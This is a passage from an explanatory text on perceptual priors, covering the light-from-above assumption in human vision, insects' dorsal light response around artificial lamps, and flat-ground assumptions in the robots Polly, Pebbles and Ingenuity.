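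Sun compared lamps at 30, 60 and 90 degrees to the left and right of the vertical, and at each angle her observers did better on average with the lamp on the left. If people simply preferred light from directly above, the two sides should have given equal results. The size of the shift varied between observers. One did best with light from between 30 and 60 degrees left of the vertical, while a curve fitted to another's results put the best angle at 16 degrees.

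Sun and Perona (1998), in *Where is the sun?*, reported a strong correlation between handedness and the preference for light from the left, and found the same preference in two thousand years of art. Sun's thesis had suggested that handedness could matter because right-handed people tend to put a desk lamp on the left, so that the working hand does not cast a shadow on the page. Classrooms often have windows on the left for the same reason, and over the years people may come to expect light from that side. A right-handed painter also has a practical reason to light the easel from the left, which makes the paintings weaker evidence of what other people expect to see.

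Later experiments confirmed the leftward shift but cast doubt on handedness as the explanation. Mamassian and Goutcher (2001), in *Prior knowledge on the illumination position*, asked people about the shapes they saw and found an average shift of 26 degrees to the left, with a similar bias in left-handers and right-handers. Andrews, Aisenberg and colleagues (2013) compared readers of English, which runs from left to right, with readers of Hebrew, which runs from right to left. Their *Cross-cultural Effects on the Assumed Light Source Direction* reports a leftward shift among the English readers and a significantly smaller one among the Hebrew readers. Handedness made no difference in either group. The habit of scanning a page from one side is therefore a better candidate than handedness, though other differences between the two groups could also explain the result.

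The leftward shift is hard to justify by the sun's position, but it causes few mistakes. Suppose someone always assumes a lamp is 26 degrees left of vertical and uses that to decide whether a shape is a bump or a hollow. They will be right whenever the real lamp is within 90 degrees of the assumed one. Among lamps above the horizontal, only those in the last 26 degrees on the right would cause a mistake.

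Real observers are less rigid than this. When researchers estimated each observer's full set of expectations, they found that everyone gives some weight to every direction. The weight peaks above and to the left, and the shape of the peak differs from person to person. In Wilson's terms, the assumption is a soft bias, since it ranks the possible lamp positions without excluding any of them.

### Whether people are born with the assumption

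Light has come mostly from above for as long as there have been eyes, so evolution could have built the assumption in. People could also learn it, because they see the effects of overhead light every day. To separate the two explanations, researchers need an animal that has grown up under different light. In 1970 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger reported an experiment in which he raised chickens in an environment lit from below, where a bump is bright underneath. After training them to tell real bumps from real hollows, he tested them with pictures in which only the shading indicated depth. The chickens responded as though the light came from above, whereas birds that had learned from experience should have taken a bright lower edge as the sign of a bump.

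In 1950, Eckhard Hess had found that chicks also raised with light from below came to peck more at photographs of grain shaded as if lit from below. A chick may peck at a picture because it looks like familiar food, though, without seeing any depth in it. Hershberger trained his birds with real relief, so his experiment is the better test of what they saw as raised, and it suggests that chickens are born with the assumption that light comes from above. It doesn't show whether humans are too. *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, discussed below, mentions reports that chimpanzees assume light from the side, so even our closest relatives may differ from us.

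Researchers cannot raise children under light from below, so they have studied how early the assumption appears. Granrud, Yonas and Opland (1985) showed infants two pictured discs, one of which would look like a bump to a viewer who assumes light comes from above. Infants tend to reach for things that stick out. Seven-month-olds reached for the apparent bump 63% of the time, while five-month-olds showed no preference.

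Stone and Pascalis (2010), in *Footprints Sticking Out of the Sand (Part I)*, question the strength of the 63% figure as evidence. It comes from 24 infants, after the experimenters excluded 14 others who did not cooperate, and it leaves out trials in which an infant reached for both discs. Reaching for both may mean the discs looked alike to the infant. Including those trials, split evenly between the two discs, would bring the figure closer to 50%.

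Stone and Pascalis tested 171 children aged between four and a half and nearly eleven. They used five natural images, such as a footprint in sand, and five embossed symbols, such as a square. Each child saw every image twice, once upright and once upside down, for two seconds each time, and said whether the shape went in or stuck out. An answer counted as correct if it was consistent with light coming from above. A child who always gave the same answer would score 10 out of 20, so a tendency to see every shape as a bump could not be mistaken for an assumption about light.

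The scores rose steadily with age, and this line fitted the averages of the age groups closely:

$$\text{correct answers out of 20} = 7.65 + 0.84 \times \text{age in years}$$

The line gives about 12 correct answers at age five and 16 at age ten. The youngest group, with an average age of 4.8, did not do significantly better than chance. Children did better with the natural images, averaging 7.7 out of 10 against 6.8 for the symbols, but they improved at about the same rate on both. Stone and Pascalis suggest that they did better with the natural images because those have more varied shading. Younger children also tended to see the symbols as hollow whichever way up they were, which explains some of the difference.

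When they extended their lines backwards to estimate the age at which the assumption first appears, they got 21 months for the natural images and 46 months for the symbols. The same calculation on Yonas and colleagues' 1979 results, from children aged three to eight, gave nine months. These estimates differ too much to show when the assumption first appears. The older results may also be unreliable, because it is unclear whether the experimenters praised correct answers. If they did, the children could have learned to pick the disc with the brighter top without seeing a bump.

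The rise with age is better established than its cause. Children may be learning where light comes from, or just getting better at noticing which edge of a shape is bright, and Stone and Pascalis acknowledge that their data can't show which. They think the change is unlikely to be purely innate. A weak inborn tendency that experience strengthens would fit both their results and the infant results. Their data are evidence against a strong inborn rule like the one in Hershberger's chickens, because children with such a rule would not perform near chance at age four.

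Adults can still revise the assumption. In *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) had people look at virtual discs and touch them through a device that pushed back against the finger to simulate a surface. The discs felt as they would if the light had moved to one side, so a disc that looked hollow might feel like a bump. After this training, people judged new discs by sight alone as though the light came from closer to the new direction. The change carried over to a different task, so they had learned more than the right answers for particular pictures.

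This result shows that people can adjust the assumption, but not where it first comes from, because they could be born with a starting value and adjust it later. The adjustment also has limits. *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* (2007) describes an experiment in which the preference for convex shapes changed in a search task but the assumption about light did not. Fast search was also the task in which Adams's observers did not correct for a tilted head. People seem to use a more rigid form of the assumption when they scan a display quickly than when they judge a single shape.

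The imagined robot failed in the hall with floor lamps because it assumed one fixed direction of light. People can learn more than one. Kerrigan and Adams (2013), in *Learning Different Light Prior Distributions for Different Contexts*, used touch to train observers for a few hours on shapes under red and green light. The red light came from roughly overhead, and the green light came from a direction 10 degrees away. The observers learned to judge shapes differently depending on the colour of the light, and they learned more when red and green trials were mixed than when one colour followed the other. But 10 degrees is far less than the change from a ceiling lamp to a floor lamp, and the observers could tell from the colour which setting they were in.

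### How easily other evidence overrides it

The light-from-above assumption looks powerful in the disc display because the display has no other cues to where the light is. Most real scenes do have such cues, including cast shadows, highlights and familiar objects. *The Human Visual System's Assumption That Light Comes from Above Is Weak* (Morgenstern, Murray and Harris, 2011) reports how people judged shape when lighting cues of this kind conflicted with the assumption, and concludes that the assumption is weak.

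Observers' judgements fitted a weighted compromise between the assumed light direction and the direction that the cues indicated, rather than a switch from one to the other. This is like adding two arrows. In an invented example, the assumption is an arrow of length 1 pointing straight up, and the cues are an arrow of length 4 pointing to the right. The combined arrow points 76 degrees away from the vertical, only 14 degrees from where the cues pointed. Morgenstern and colleagues found that the assumption had surprisingly little weight, and that cues observers could barely perceive were enough to override it.

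A low weight makes sense because light comes from above only on average. In a particular room or at a particular hour, it may come from a window or a low sun. A visible shadow is evidence about the scene in front of the observer, while the assumption only summarises other scenes. The robot had no such evidence, so it had to rely entirely on its prior.

*The perception of shape from shading in a new light* reports that a real lamp near the observer influenced the relief that people saw in a flat picture, even when the lamp's light could not reach the picture. Stone and Pascalis tested children in school rooms with ordinary overhead lighting, so some of the older children's success could reflect a growing ability to take account of the lamps in the room. Repeating the test with the lamps at floor level would show how much of their success depended on this ability.

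Sun's thesis found that stereoscopic depth could not overturn the preference for convex shapes lit from the upper left. This result seems to contradict the findings above, but her stereoscopic pictures gave observers information about shape, while Morgenstern and colleagues gave them information about light. Sun also used a fast search task, in which the assumption appears to be least flexible.

Some of the evidence that vision assumes light comes from above may instead reflect a preference for seeing surfaces as leaning away from the viewer towards the top, as the ground does. In experiments with pictures of curved surfaces, researchers put the lamp at the viewer's position, so that the light came from neither above nor below. Turning the pictures upside down changed the perceived relief as much as it had with overhead light. The same thing happened when texture or motion showed the surface's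 shape and there was no useful shading. The preference would explain these results, but not why plain shaded discs reverse, because the discs have no overall slope. A reversal in a more complicated picture could come from this preference, so it doesn't prove that vision makes an assumption about light.

Mazzilli and Schofield note that overhead light is only one of the lighting assumptions people use. People also have expectations about diffuse light, such as that from an overcast sky. Less of this light reaches the bottom of a hollow than the top of a ridge, so someone who expects it will tend to see dark areas as deep.

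### Craters that look like hills

The assumption misleads viewers most in pictures that show relief from directly overhead, which have no horizon and often no familiar object to help viewers correct the mistake. The conference abstract *Where is the sun?* (Sun and Perona, 1996) introduces the assumption with the best-known example, the moon crater illusion. When sunlight comes from the bottom of a photograph, it lights the top wall of each crater and leaves the bottom wall in shade. People tend to see a dome because a bump lit from above is also bright at the top. Knowing that the moon has craters doesn't reliably stop the illusion.

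Satellite images of the Earth have the same problem. Many imaging satellites pass overhead in the late morning, when the sun over Europe, North America and most of Asia is in the south-east. Maps put north at the top, so the light in these images comes from the lower right. Mamassian and Goutcher's average observer expects light from 26 degrees left of vertical. On a north-up map, that is a compass bearing of 334 degrees, nearly opposite the late-morning sun. As a result, valleys look like ridges, and rivers seem to run along the tops of them. South of the tropics the midday sun is in the north, so the illusion is much less common.

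*Prevalence of the Terrain Reversal Effect in Satellite Imagery* (Bernabé-Poveda and Çöltekin, 2015) reports an online test of the effect with 535 people. Participants judged whether a landform was a valley or a ridge, or which of two points was higher. They did well on images chosen to be free of the illusion, but rotating the same images by 180 degrees produced a very strong illusion. Because the terrain and the sunlight were the same in both versions, the rotation must have caused the errors.

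Cartographers conventionally draw shaded maps as if lit from the north-west, at the upper left of the map, although the midday sun is never there in Europe. Biland and Çöltekin (2017) tested this convention in *An Empirical Assessment of the Impact of the Light Direction on the Relief Inversion Effect in Shaded Relief Maps* and found that people identified landforms more accurately when the light came from the north-north-west instead. That direction, a bearing of 337.5 degrees, is less than 4 degrees from the average in Mamassian and Goutcher's experiment, compared with 19 degrees for the north-west.

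The lighting in a satellite image is fixed when the image is taken, which makes it harder to correct. Turning the image upside down makes hills look raised again but puts south at the top. Reversing light and dark also works, but it makes the colours unnatural. Mapmakers can instead overlay computed shading from the north-west, which keeps north at the top, though some of the original shadows then conflict with the new ones. When users rotate a shaded map on a screen, a program can redraw it so that the light still comes from the upper left. It can't do this for a photograph, so a user who rotates one may see valleys become ridges.

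## Flying insects that treat the brightest direction as up

Flying insects depend on the assumption that the brightest direction is up to stay in the air. This works under an open sky but can make them crash near a lamp. People similarly assume that light comes from above, so they may see a ridge where there is a valley when they misjudge the light in a photograph.

An insect needs to know which way is up because its wings push it mainly towards its back. This push holds it up while it is level, but drives it sideways if it rolls onto its side and towards the ground if it turns over. Humans sense gravity with the inner ear, but according to Scientific American's *Why Insects Are Lured to Lights in the Night*, an insect's sense organs are so small, and its accelerations so rapid, that it can't immediately tell above from below.

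A hanging weight responds to acceleration just as it responds to gravity, so it can't reliably show which way is down during flight. When an airliner makes a smooth banked turn, the drinks stay level with the tray tables even though the tables slope relative to the ground. A passenger with the blind down can't tell from the drink that the aircraft is banking. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, reconstructed the forces on flying insects and found that the push from the air kept to a narrow range of directions relative to the body, forward and towards the dorsal side. A weight hanging from the insect would therefore settle in nearly the same position whether the insect was level or on its side, leaving its orientation underdetermined.

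Insects also sense rotation. Flies do so partly with halteres, small vibrating organs behind the wings. But most of these senses measure how fast the body is turning, not which way up it is. An insect that worked out its orientation by adding up its turns would accumulate errors, and a steady error of one degree per second would reach 60 degrees after a minute. Dragonflies and butterflies are large enough for the air to help keep them upright, but smaller insects such as flies can't rely on this.

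The sky provides the missing information because it is brighter than the ground even at night, especially in ultraviolet and blue light. Most flying insects have a reflex called the dorsal light response, which turns their backs towards the brightest part of their surroundings. If a gust rolls an insect to the right, the bright sky shifts towards its left side, and the insect rolls left until its back faces the sky again. This heuristic replaces a difficult measurement with an easy one. It assumes that more light comes down from the sky than up from the ground, as the researchers explained in an article for a general audience in The World (2024).

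### The same reflex in fish

Erich von Holst first studied the response in 1935, in a wrasse, a kind of sea fish. Fish also sense gravity with the inner ear, and their brains combine the direction of gravity with the direction of light, so a fish lit from one side tilts its back partly towards the light. *Correlating relative light sensitivity to retinal visual gene expression patterns* (Potkamp, Zhemchuzhnikova and colleagues, 2026) used this tilt to measure colour vision in 99 freshwater fish from the cichlid family. Each fish had a green light on one side and a blue or red light on the other. It leaned towards whichever light looked brighter to it, so the two presumably looked equally bright when it swam upright.

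The influence of light depends on what other information the fish has. In a test described in *A Late Role for bmp2b in the Morphogenesis of Semicircular Canal Ducts*, zebrafish that cannot detect gravity turn their backs towards a lamp at the side of the tank, but the lamp has no immediate effect on normal zebrafish. Lampreys, which are jawless fish, also lean towards a side light. But in *Spatial Orientation in the Lamprey* (1995), Ullén, Deliagina and colleagues found that lampreys still swam with their backs up after both eyes were removed. Light seems to adjust a lamprey's sense of balance without being essential to it.

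A fish may benefit from using both light and gravity to find which way is up. In turbulent water, its inner ear can confuse acceleration with gravity, a problem insects also have, and light can correct the error. Gravity limits how far a light in the wrong place can tilt the fish.

### Filming insects around lamps

Researchers had already demonstrated the response in tethered insects, but small insects flying freely in the dark were hard to film. Fabian and colleagues made 477 recordings in Costa Rica with pairs of high-speed cameras, using infrared light that they assumed insects could not see. The recordings include moths, beetles, flies, wasps and insects from six other orders.

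Insects flew in three unusual ways near the lamps, and rarely did so in the dark. Some orbited the lamp with their bodies banked towards it. Others flew away from the lamp, climbing steeply and losing speed until they stalled. Insects that flew directly over a lamp often turned upside down and dived towards the ground.

All three follow from an insect turning its back to the lamp. When the lamp is to one side, the insect banks, and part of the push from its wings pulls it round in a curve. For level flight at speed v with a bank angle φ, the radius of the turn is

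$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\varphi}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. An insect flying at 2 metres per second and banked by 45 degrees would circle with a radius of about 40 centimetres. If the lamp is behind the insect, turning its back to the light raises its nose, so it climbs and stalls. If the lamp is below, the insect has to turn over to face its back towards it.

To measure this tilt, the team flew insects in a tent two metres wide at Imperial College London. They glued a tiny frame with three reflective markers to each insect's back, and infrared cameras tracked the frame's position and orientation. The main tests used two kinds of dragonfly, which fly by day, and three species of moth. The tilt score in the table runs from −1 (leaning directly away from the lamp) to 1 (leaning directly towards it).

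| Insect | Median bank under diffuse overhead light | Median bank near a lamp | Tilt score near a lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common darter dragonfly | 11.9° | 43.8° | 0.84 |
| Migrant hawker dragonfly | 20.2° | 29.3° | 0.79 |
| Yellow underwing moths (two species) | 13.9° | 48.0° | 0.82 |
| Lorquin's atlas moth | 8.7° | 30.7° | 0.82 |

The darters' score fell to 0.17 when the lamp was off. Near the lamp, all these insects flew mostly at right angles to its direction rather than towards it. The evidence is stronger for the darters, since the team tested twelve of them but only two hawkers and three atlas moths.

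### Moving the light above or below

If insects crash because they mistake the lamp for the sky, a lamp that imitates the sky should not disrupt their flight. Fabian and colleagues tested this in the field with an ultraviolet lamp and a white sheet. When they spread the sheet on the ground and shone the lamp down onto it, insects flying above it turned over, tumbled and crashed. When they stretched the sheet overhead and shone the lamp up at it, insects flew beneath it without circling or gathering at the lamp.

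They also divided the length of each insect's path by the straight-line distance between its start and end, so a straight path would have a ratio of 1. The median ratio was 3.21 around a bare lamp and 1.21 under the lit sheet. Whether artificial light trapped the insects therefore depended on its direction and spread, not just its presence.

Smaller insects, up to two centimetres long, had the same difficulty in a clear box. When ultraviolet light came from above, they flew steadily up to the ceiling. When it came from below, every kind except vinegar flies tilted, turned over soon after take-off and crashed. The other flies crashed despite their halteres, which suggests that these organs cannot make up for a wrong estimate of the vertical. But none of the flies crashed over a white LED, so the colour of the light matters, at least for flies.

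The other exception was the oleander hawkmoth. Three of these moths made 71 recorded flights in the tent, some directly over upward-facing lamps, without orbiting or turning over. Their tilt score was 0.24. But lamps outdoors readily trap this species, so the moths can't be immune in general. Fabian and colleagues suggest that some insects suppress the reflex in certain states, or respond only to particular wavelengths. Species may also depend on light to different degrees. *Flight in the dark* (Maya, Lerner and colleagues, 2026) reports that flying insects respond to darkness in different ways.

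### A simulated insect

The films show that insects tilt towards lamps but don't show whether the tilt is enough to trap them, so Fabian and colleagues simulated an insect whose wings always push in the same direction relative to its body. One steering rule turned the insect's back towards the lamp at a rate of k<sub>1</sub> times the angle between its back and the lamp. A second turned its back towards the true vertical at a rate of k<sub>2</sub> times the angle between its back and the vertical, to represent whatever else helps an insect stay upright. A third kept its body pointing along its path.

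If we leave out the third rule and put the lamp level with the insect, the first two balance when the insect's back has tilted away from the vertical by

$$90^\circ \times \frac{k_1}{k_1+k_2}$$

If the two strengths were equal, the tilt would be 45 degrees. Fabian and colleagues set k<sub>1</sub> to 15 and k<sub>2</sub> to 1 in their main examples, which gives 84 degrees. A side-lit fish makes the same kind of compromise but gives the light far less weight.

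The simulated insect orbited, stalled or turned over depending on where it started. The team ran 300 simulations with random settings to check that this did not depend on well-chosen ones. The typical insect stayed at about the same distance from the lamp, but moved away at 1.85 metres per second when its response to light was switched off. The simulation shows that insects would not need to be attracted to the lamp to stay near it, though it doesn't prove that real insects work this way.

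### Moonlight, heat and escape

An older theory holds that insects navigate by the moon and mistake lamps for it. The moon is so far away that it stays in the same direction while an insect flies straight, so an insect can hold its course by keeping the moon at a fixed angle. If it does this with a nearby lamp, it has to keep turning. Let α be the angle between its heading and the lamp, r<sub>0</sub> its starting distance and φ the angle it has travelled around the lamp, in radians. Its distance is then

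$$r = r_0\,e^{-\varphi\cot\alpha}$$

An insect that kept the lamp 80 degrees from its heading would spiral inwards, and each circuit would cut its distance from the lamp to a third.

Fabian and colleagues did not see such spirals, and a faulty compass would not explain why insects stall or turn over. They also tested the theory by switching between two lamps while insects were circling. An insect using a compass should keep the light on the same side of its body. In 25 of the 37 trials in which an insect went on to circle the new lamp, it reversed direction, which put the light on its other side. The moon theory also does not easily explain the range of insects affected. Yash Sondhi, one of the researchers, told Physics World that the theory seemed to ignore a lot of basic ecology.

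Even before these experiments, there were reasons to doubt that insects seek the heat of a lamp. LEDs add another, because they trap large numbers of insects while giving off almost no infrared radiation. Most insects in the recordings flew across the direction of the light. If they were trying to escape through what looked like a gap in foliage, as another theory holds, they would have flown straight at it. Being blinded by the lamp, which some researchers had proposed, might well make night-flying insects fly erratically, but it would not explain why they kept turning their backs to the lamp.

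### What the reflex leaves unexplained

The field cameras covered a space about two metres across, so they could not show how insects reached the lamp. Fabian and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers released 50 moths 85 metres from a light and tracked them. Only two ended their flight at the light, which suggests that lamps mostly catch insects that are already passing. The University of Würzburg, where Jacqueline Degen led the tracking work, reports that the disorientation also depends on whether the moon is above the horizon, for reasons the researchers do not yet understand.

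The dorsal light response, a reflex for staying level, does not easily explain some other results. *Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina* (2025) reports indoor tests in which 45 of 133 male moths flew directly towards a lamp, but only one of 121 females that were not laying eggs did. The tests did not examine the dorsal light response, and the females may simply have been less inclined to fly. Still, the reflex does not explain why a third of the males headed for the lamp. Nor does it explain why wax moths walked on a lamp more often as it became brighter, as Jägerbrand, Andersson and Nilsson Tengelin found in *Dose–effects in behavioural responses of moths to light* (2023).

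Artificial light can also disturb navigation without affecting balance. *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* (2025) describes moths that headed for the darkest part of the sky, away from the glow of cities, when they should have been migrating south. In an indoor flight simulator, moths of the same species also chose the darker side, and they changed direction when the experimenters swapped the bright and dark sides.

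Insects manage to fly at dawn, at the edge of a forest and under a low moon, even though the brightest direction is not overhead. Fabian and colleagues say they don't know why insects don't tilt towards the moon or the low sun. Insects may adapt to uneven brightness, or the reflex may need a stronger contrast than natural light usually has. "The brightest direction is up" is therefore probably a simplification of the real rule. It is still the best explanation of what insects do within a metre or so of a lamp, because it accounts for all three flight patterns and for the effect of moving the light.

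### Why the insect cannot tell that the rule has failed

The eyes and reflex of an insect circling a lamp work normally. The insect turns its back to the brightest region, as its ancestors did when that region was the sky. Near a lamp, the brightest region is no longer a reliable sign of which way is up. Only the surroundings have changed, though Kimbrough (2024), in *Like a moth to a flame*, calls the result "a reflex gone wrong". The change in surroundings is a distribution shift, like the robot's move to the hall with lamps in the floor.

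Insects that turn over above a lamp often right themselves after falling below it, because the brightest direction there is up. The same reflex that overturned them also rights them, so their recovery doesn't show that they have corrected the error. They then climb above the lamp and turn over again. Half of the field recordings last less than two seconds, too short to show whether an insect would eventually learn to ignore the lamp.

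Other cues could in principle reveal the mistake. Engineers have shown that a flying robot can estimate the direction of gravity by combining its rotation rate with the movement of the scene across its camera. Insects may have a similar ability, since darters stay partly upright in complete darkness. Near a bright lamp, however, the light evidently has a stronger effect, and the insect has no separate signal that the brightest direction is no longer up.

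People can recognize the mistake and change the lamps that cause it. Fabian and colleagues recommend reducing unshielded and upward-facing lights, as well as reflections from the ground, so that the sky is more often the brightest thing an insect sees.

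## Robots with a built-in assumption about the ground

Biologists had to infer the insects' assumption from films of their flight, but engineers can write down a robot's assumptions before it moves. The designers of three robots wrote down the assumption that the ground was flat, and each robot relied on it to navigate with a single camera. Polly guided visitors round an office floor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1990s. Pebbles, a small tracked vehicle, drove over gravel and carpet in the same laboratory a few years later. Ingenuity was a helicopter that NASA, the American space agency, flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024.

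### Polly's flat floor and plain carpet

Ian Horswill built Polly to find out how far knowledge of a building could simplify a robot's vision. The robot wandered the corridors of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and offered a tour to anyone who approached. Its camera pointed at the floor and captured only people's legs and feet, so it asked them to accept by waving a foot. Horswill (1993) estimated in *Polly* that a copy would cost less than $10,000. The program had fewer than a thousand lines and processed about 15 images a second, each 64 by 48 pixels.

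To avoid obstacles, Polly needed the distance to the nearest one in each direction. A single picture isn't enough to determine this, because a small box nearby and a large box far away can fill the same part of the picture. Horswill therefore added two assumptions. The ground-plane constraint was that all obstacles rest on a flat floor. The background-texture constraint was that the carpet has a known, regular texture, which in this laboratory meant no visible texture.

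The first assumption turns height in the picture into distance. If a camera at height H above a flat floor looks straight ahead, a point on the floor at distance Z appears below the horizon by

$$\text{drop} = \frac{fH}{Z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Z = \frac{fH}{\text{drop}}$$

where f is the focal length of the camera, measured in dots. Take an invented camera half a metre above the floor with a focal length of 40 dots. A chair leg one metre away meets the floor 20 rows below the horizon, one two metres away meets it 10 rows below, and one four metres away only 5 rows below. Tilting the camera changes the formula, but farther points on the floor still appear higher in the picture. Polly could therefore use the row number itself as its measure of distance, without converting it to metres.

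The estimate is less precise at long range. A mistake of one row changes it by about 5 centimetres for the nearest chair but can change it by a metre for the farthest. The formula also gives the wrong distance for anything that doesn't touch the floor. The edge of a table 40 centimetres up and one metre away appears only 4 rows below the horizon, so the formula puts it five metres away.

Polly still had to tell floor from obstacle. Horswill admits that in general this is, if anything, harder than measuring distance, so exchanging one problem for the other looks like a bad bargain. It pays off because of the second assumption. On a plain carpet, any sharp change in brightness must belong to something other than the carpet, and a program can find such changes with very little computing. For each column x of the picture, Polly calculated

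$$\text{distance}(x) = \min\{\,y : \text{the dot at } (x, y) \text{ is not floor}\,\}$$

where y counts rows from the bottom. The steps were these:

1. Smooth the picture and mark each dot where the brightness changes sharply.
2. Go up each column from the bottom until the first marked dot, and record its row.
3. Find the smallest row number on the left side, on the right side and in the central third.
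4. Set the speed in proportion to the central number minus a fixed stopping distance, and steer to keep the left and right numbers equal.

When something came closer than the stopping distance, the calculated speed was negative, so Polly backed away from people who walked at it aggressively.

Horswill designed the rest of the robot in the same way. He started from a general vision system and replaced its parts one at a time with parts that needed less computation but would produce the same behaviour under a stated condition. To find the direction of a corridor, for example, a general program might join edges into lines, calculate where each pair of lines crosses and look for a cluster of crossings. Polly instead extended each edge to one fixed row of the image and averaged the points where the edges met that row. This works if the camera's tilt never changes, the lines of the corridor dominate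 the picture and all other edges are scattered evenly. The program also reported how widely the points were spread, as a measure of confidence.

### Where Polly failed

The obstacle avoidance ran for hundreds of hours, and most of the failures Horswill reports correspond to a condition on his list. Polly's main fault was braking for strong shadows, which have edges but are not obstacles. It followed corridors on every floor he tried except the ninth, where it braked for reflections of the ceiling lights in the shiny floor. On some floors, the boundary between carpets of two colours looked like an obstacle. Horswill made the program recognise such a boundary when Polly approached it head-on and then ignore horizontal lines. This risks missing a real obstacle, whose bottom edge can also be horizontal.

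All of these errors made Polly stop when it could have gone on. In parts of the building at Brown University, Polly made the opposite error and missed walls, because the boundary between floor and wall was too faint for its edge detector. For a slow robot in an office, stopping needlessly does little harm, and less than missing a wall. This intended use, one of the grounds on Mitchell's list, therefore justified Polly's rule of treating everything as an obstacle unless it looked like carpet.

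Polly was worse at recognising places. It relied on seeing each landmark from nearly the same viewpoint, which the narrow corridors usually ensured. After swerving round an obstacle, or in a wide corridor full of junk, it could miss a landmark. It recognised the kitchen by comparing the camera's picture with a stored one, and succeeded in all ten trials heading east and eight out of ten heading west. When someone moved the water bottles in the kitchen doorway, it failed completely heading west. The stored picture had introduced an incidental assumption that the bottles would stay where they were.

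### Pebbles and ground of unknown appearance

Liana Lorigo wanted a robot for places like Mars, where nobody can specify in advance what the ground looks like. Lorigo (1996), in *Visually-Guided Obstacle Avoidance in Unstructured Environments*, kept Polly's assumption that the ground is flat but replaced the assumption that it is plain carpet. Her system assumed instead that the robot starts on safe ground, that this ground fills the bottom of the picture, and that anything that looks the same is also safe. Her robot, Pebbles, took its description of safe ground from each new picture, so it could drive on gravel or orange carpet without any change to the program.

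The program compared small windows of the picture, each 20 dots wide and 10 high. It started with the lowest window in a vertical strip and made a histogram, a count of how many dots had each value of some property. It then moved the window up one row at a time and made another histogram at each step. When a histogram differed from the lowest window's by more than a threshold, the program recorded that row as the distance to an obstacle and moved on to the next strip. Because each window contained 200 dots, a striped carpet could count as a single surface.

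Three separate modules followed this procedure. One measured how sharply brightness changed from one pixel to the next. Another measured the proportions of red, green and blue. The third measured hue (the kind of colour) and saturation (how vivid it is). Lorigo removed overall brightness from both colour measurements because the light varied even within one picture.

Each module assumes that obstacles differ from the ground in the property it measures, and each missed obstacles that another detected. In a lounge with an orange carpet, the brightness module sometimes missed a smooth bookcase whose visual texture resembled the carpet's, but the hue module easily detected the bookcase by its deep brown colour. The hue module missed thin metal chair legs that reflected the carpet's colour, but the brightness module detected their long edges.

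Lorigo tried two ways of combining the three sets of distances. The first was a weighted average that favoured whichever module gave the smoothest outline, since the edges of real obstacles rarely jump up and down from one column to the next. The second was the median in each column. If the modules placed an obstacle at rows 12, 40 and 41, the median would be 40, while a plain average would be 31. In her tests the two methods usually gave nearly identical results.

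Both methods add assumptions of their own. The median works only when at least two of the three modules are right. On a shiny blue linoleum floor, both colour modules classified the bright reflections of the ceiling lights as safe ground and the blue floor as an obstacle. The brightness module found the true boundary, but the other two outvoted it. A majority vote protects against errors that occur separately, but these two modules both depended on colour.

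The same issue affects Lorigo's defence of designing Pebbles to store nothing from earlier pictures. At about 0.3 metres per second and four pictures per second, the robot moved only 7.5 centimetres between pictures, so a mistake in one would do little harm if the next was correct. As she notes, this holds only if the errors are uncorrelated. Errors from random camera noise are uncorrelated, but an obstacle that looks like the floor in one picture will look like it in the next.

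One such obstacle was a bench in the lounge with the carpet running up its front. The picture looked the same where the floor ended, so Pebbles did not avoid the bench. Lorigo does not count this as a failure of the system, because the bench violates a condition she had stated. That is a fair description of the program, but anyone planning to use the robot would still need to know which rooms have such benches. Over more than 100 hours, Pebbles otherwise avoided walls, sofas, rocks and people who stepped in front of it.

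### What it would cost to drop an assumption

Lorigo also considered how a later system could work with fewer restrictions. The table lists what Pebbles relied on, where that failed and the remedies she suggests.

| What Pebbles relied on | Where it caused trouble | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles look different from the ground in a single picture | Carpeted bench; large bright leaves on the ground | Several pictures in sequence, or a second camera |
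| Nearby obstacles are in view | Rocks just in front of one track | A wider view, extra sensors, a smaller robot or some memory |
| The light causes no misleading edges or patches | Direct sun, the robot's own shadow, shiny floors | A camera filter, or modules that recognise shadows and reflections |
| A visible gap is wide enough | Two rocks slightly less than a robot's width apart | A stored estimate of the robot's width |
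| The ground is nearly flat | Changes of slope, which the modules do not measure | A module that detects slope, probably from motion |

Storing the robot's width is cheap. Replacing single pictures with a sequence is much harder, as Lorigo found when she tried it. When a camera moves straight ahead, points in the picture spread outwards from the centre, and near points spread faster than distant ones. This gives the distance Z of a point as

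$$Z = -\frac{x\,E_x + y\,E_y}{E_t}$$

in units of the distance the robot travels per time step. Here x and y are the point's position measured from the centre, E<sub>x</sub> and E<sub>y</sub> are the rates at which brightness changes across and up the picture, and E<sub>t</sub> is the rate at which it changes over time. The formula could in principle have detected the carpeted bench, because it does not require the bench to differ from the floor in colour or texture. But it requires the robot to move straight forward, and Pebbles made small turns and shook. These movements, together with electronic noise in the pictures, made the results useless. Lorigo would have had to exchange an assumption about how obstacles look for one about how precisely the robot moves.

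A second camera would have needed more computing. Other experimental rovers of the time avoided obstacles well with pairs of cameras, but some sent their pictures to computers elsewhere for processing. That would be impractical on Mars because radio signals take too long to get there, so Lorigo kept all the processing on board, with vision hardware that used at most 15 watts.

### Why Ingenuity needed an assumption about the ground

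Ingenuity weighed less than two kilograms and had to fly itself. Grip, Lam and Bayard explain in *Flight Control System for NASA’s Mars Helicopter* that the communication delay rules out control from Earth during a flight, and that Mars has neither satellite positioning nor a magnetic field strong enough to help with navigation. The helicopter had to estimate its own speed and position from a downward-facing black-and-white camera, a laser altimeter and sensors that measured acceleration and rotation.

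Its program picked out distinctive points on the ground, such as pebbles, and tracked them from one picture to the next. If the helicopter flies level at speed v and height h, a point directly below it moves through the camera's view at an angular rate of

$$\omega = \frac{v}{h}$$

When a robot flies at 5 metres per second and a height of 10 metres, the ground directly below moves across its view at 0.5 radians per second. The rate is the same at 10 metres per second and a height of 20 metres. From pictures of the ground alone, the robot can't distinguish a slow, low flight over small stones from a fast, high flight over large ones.

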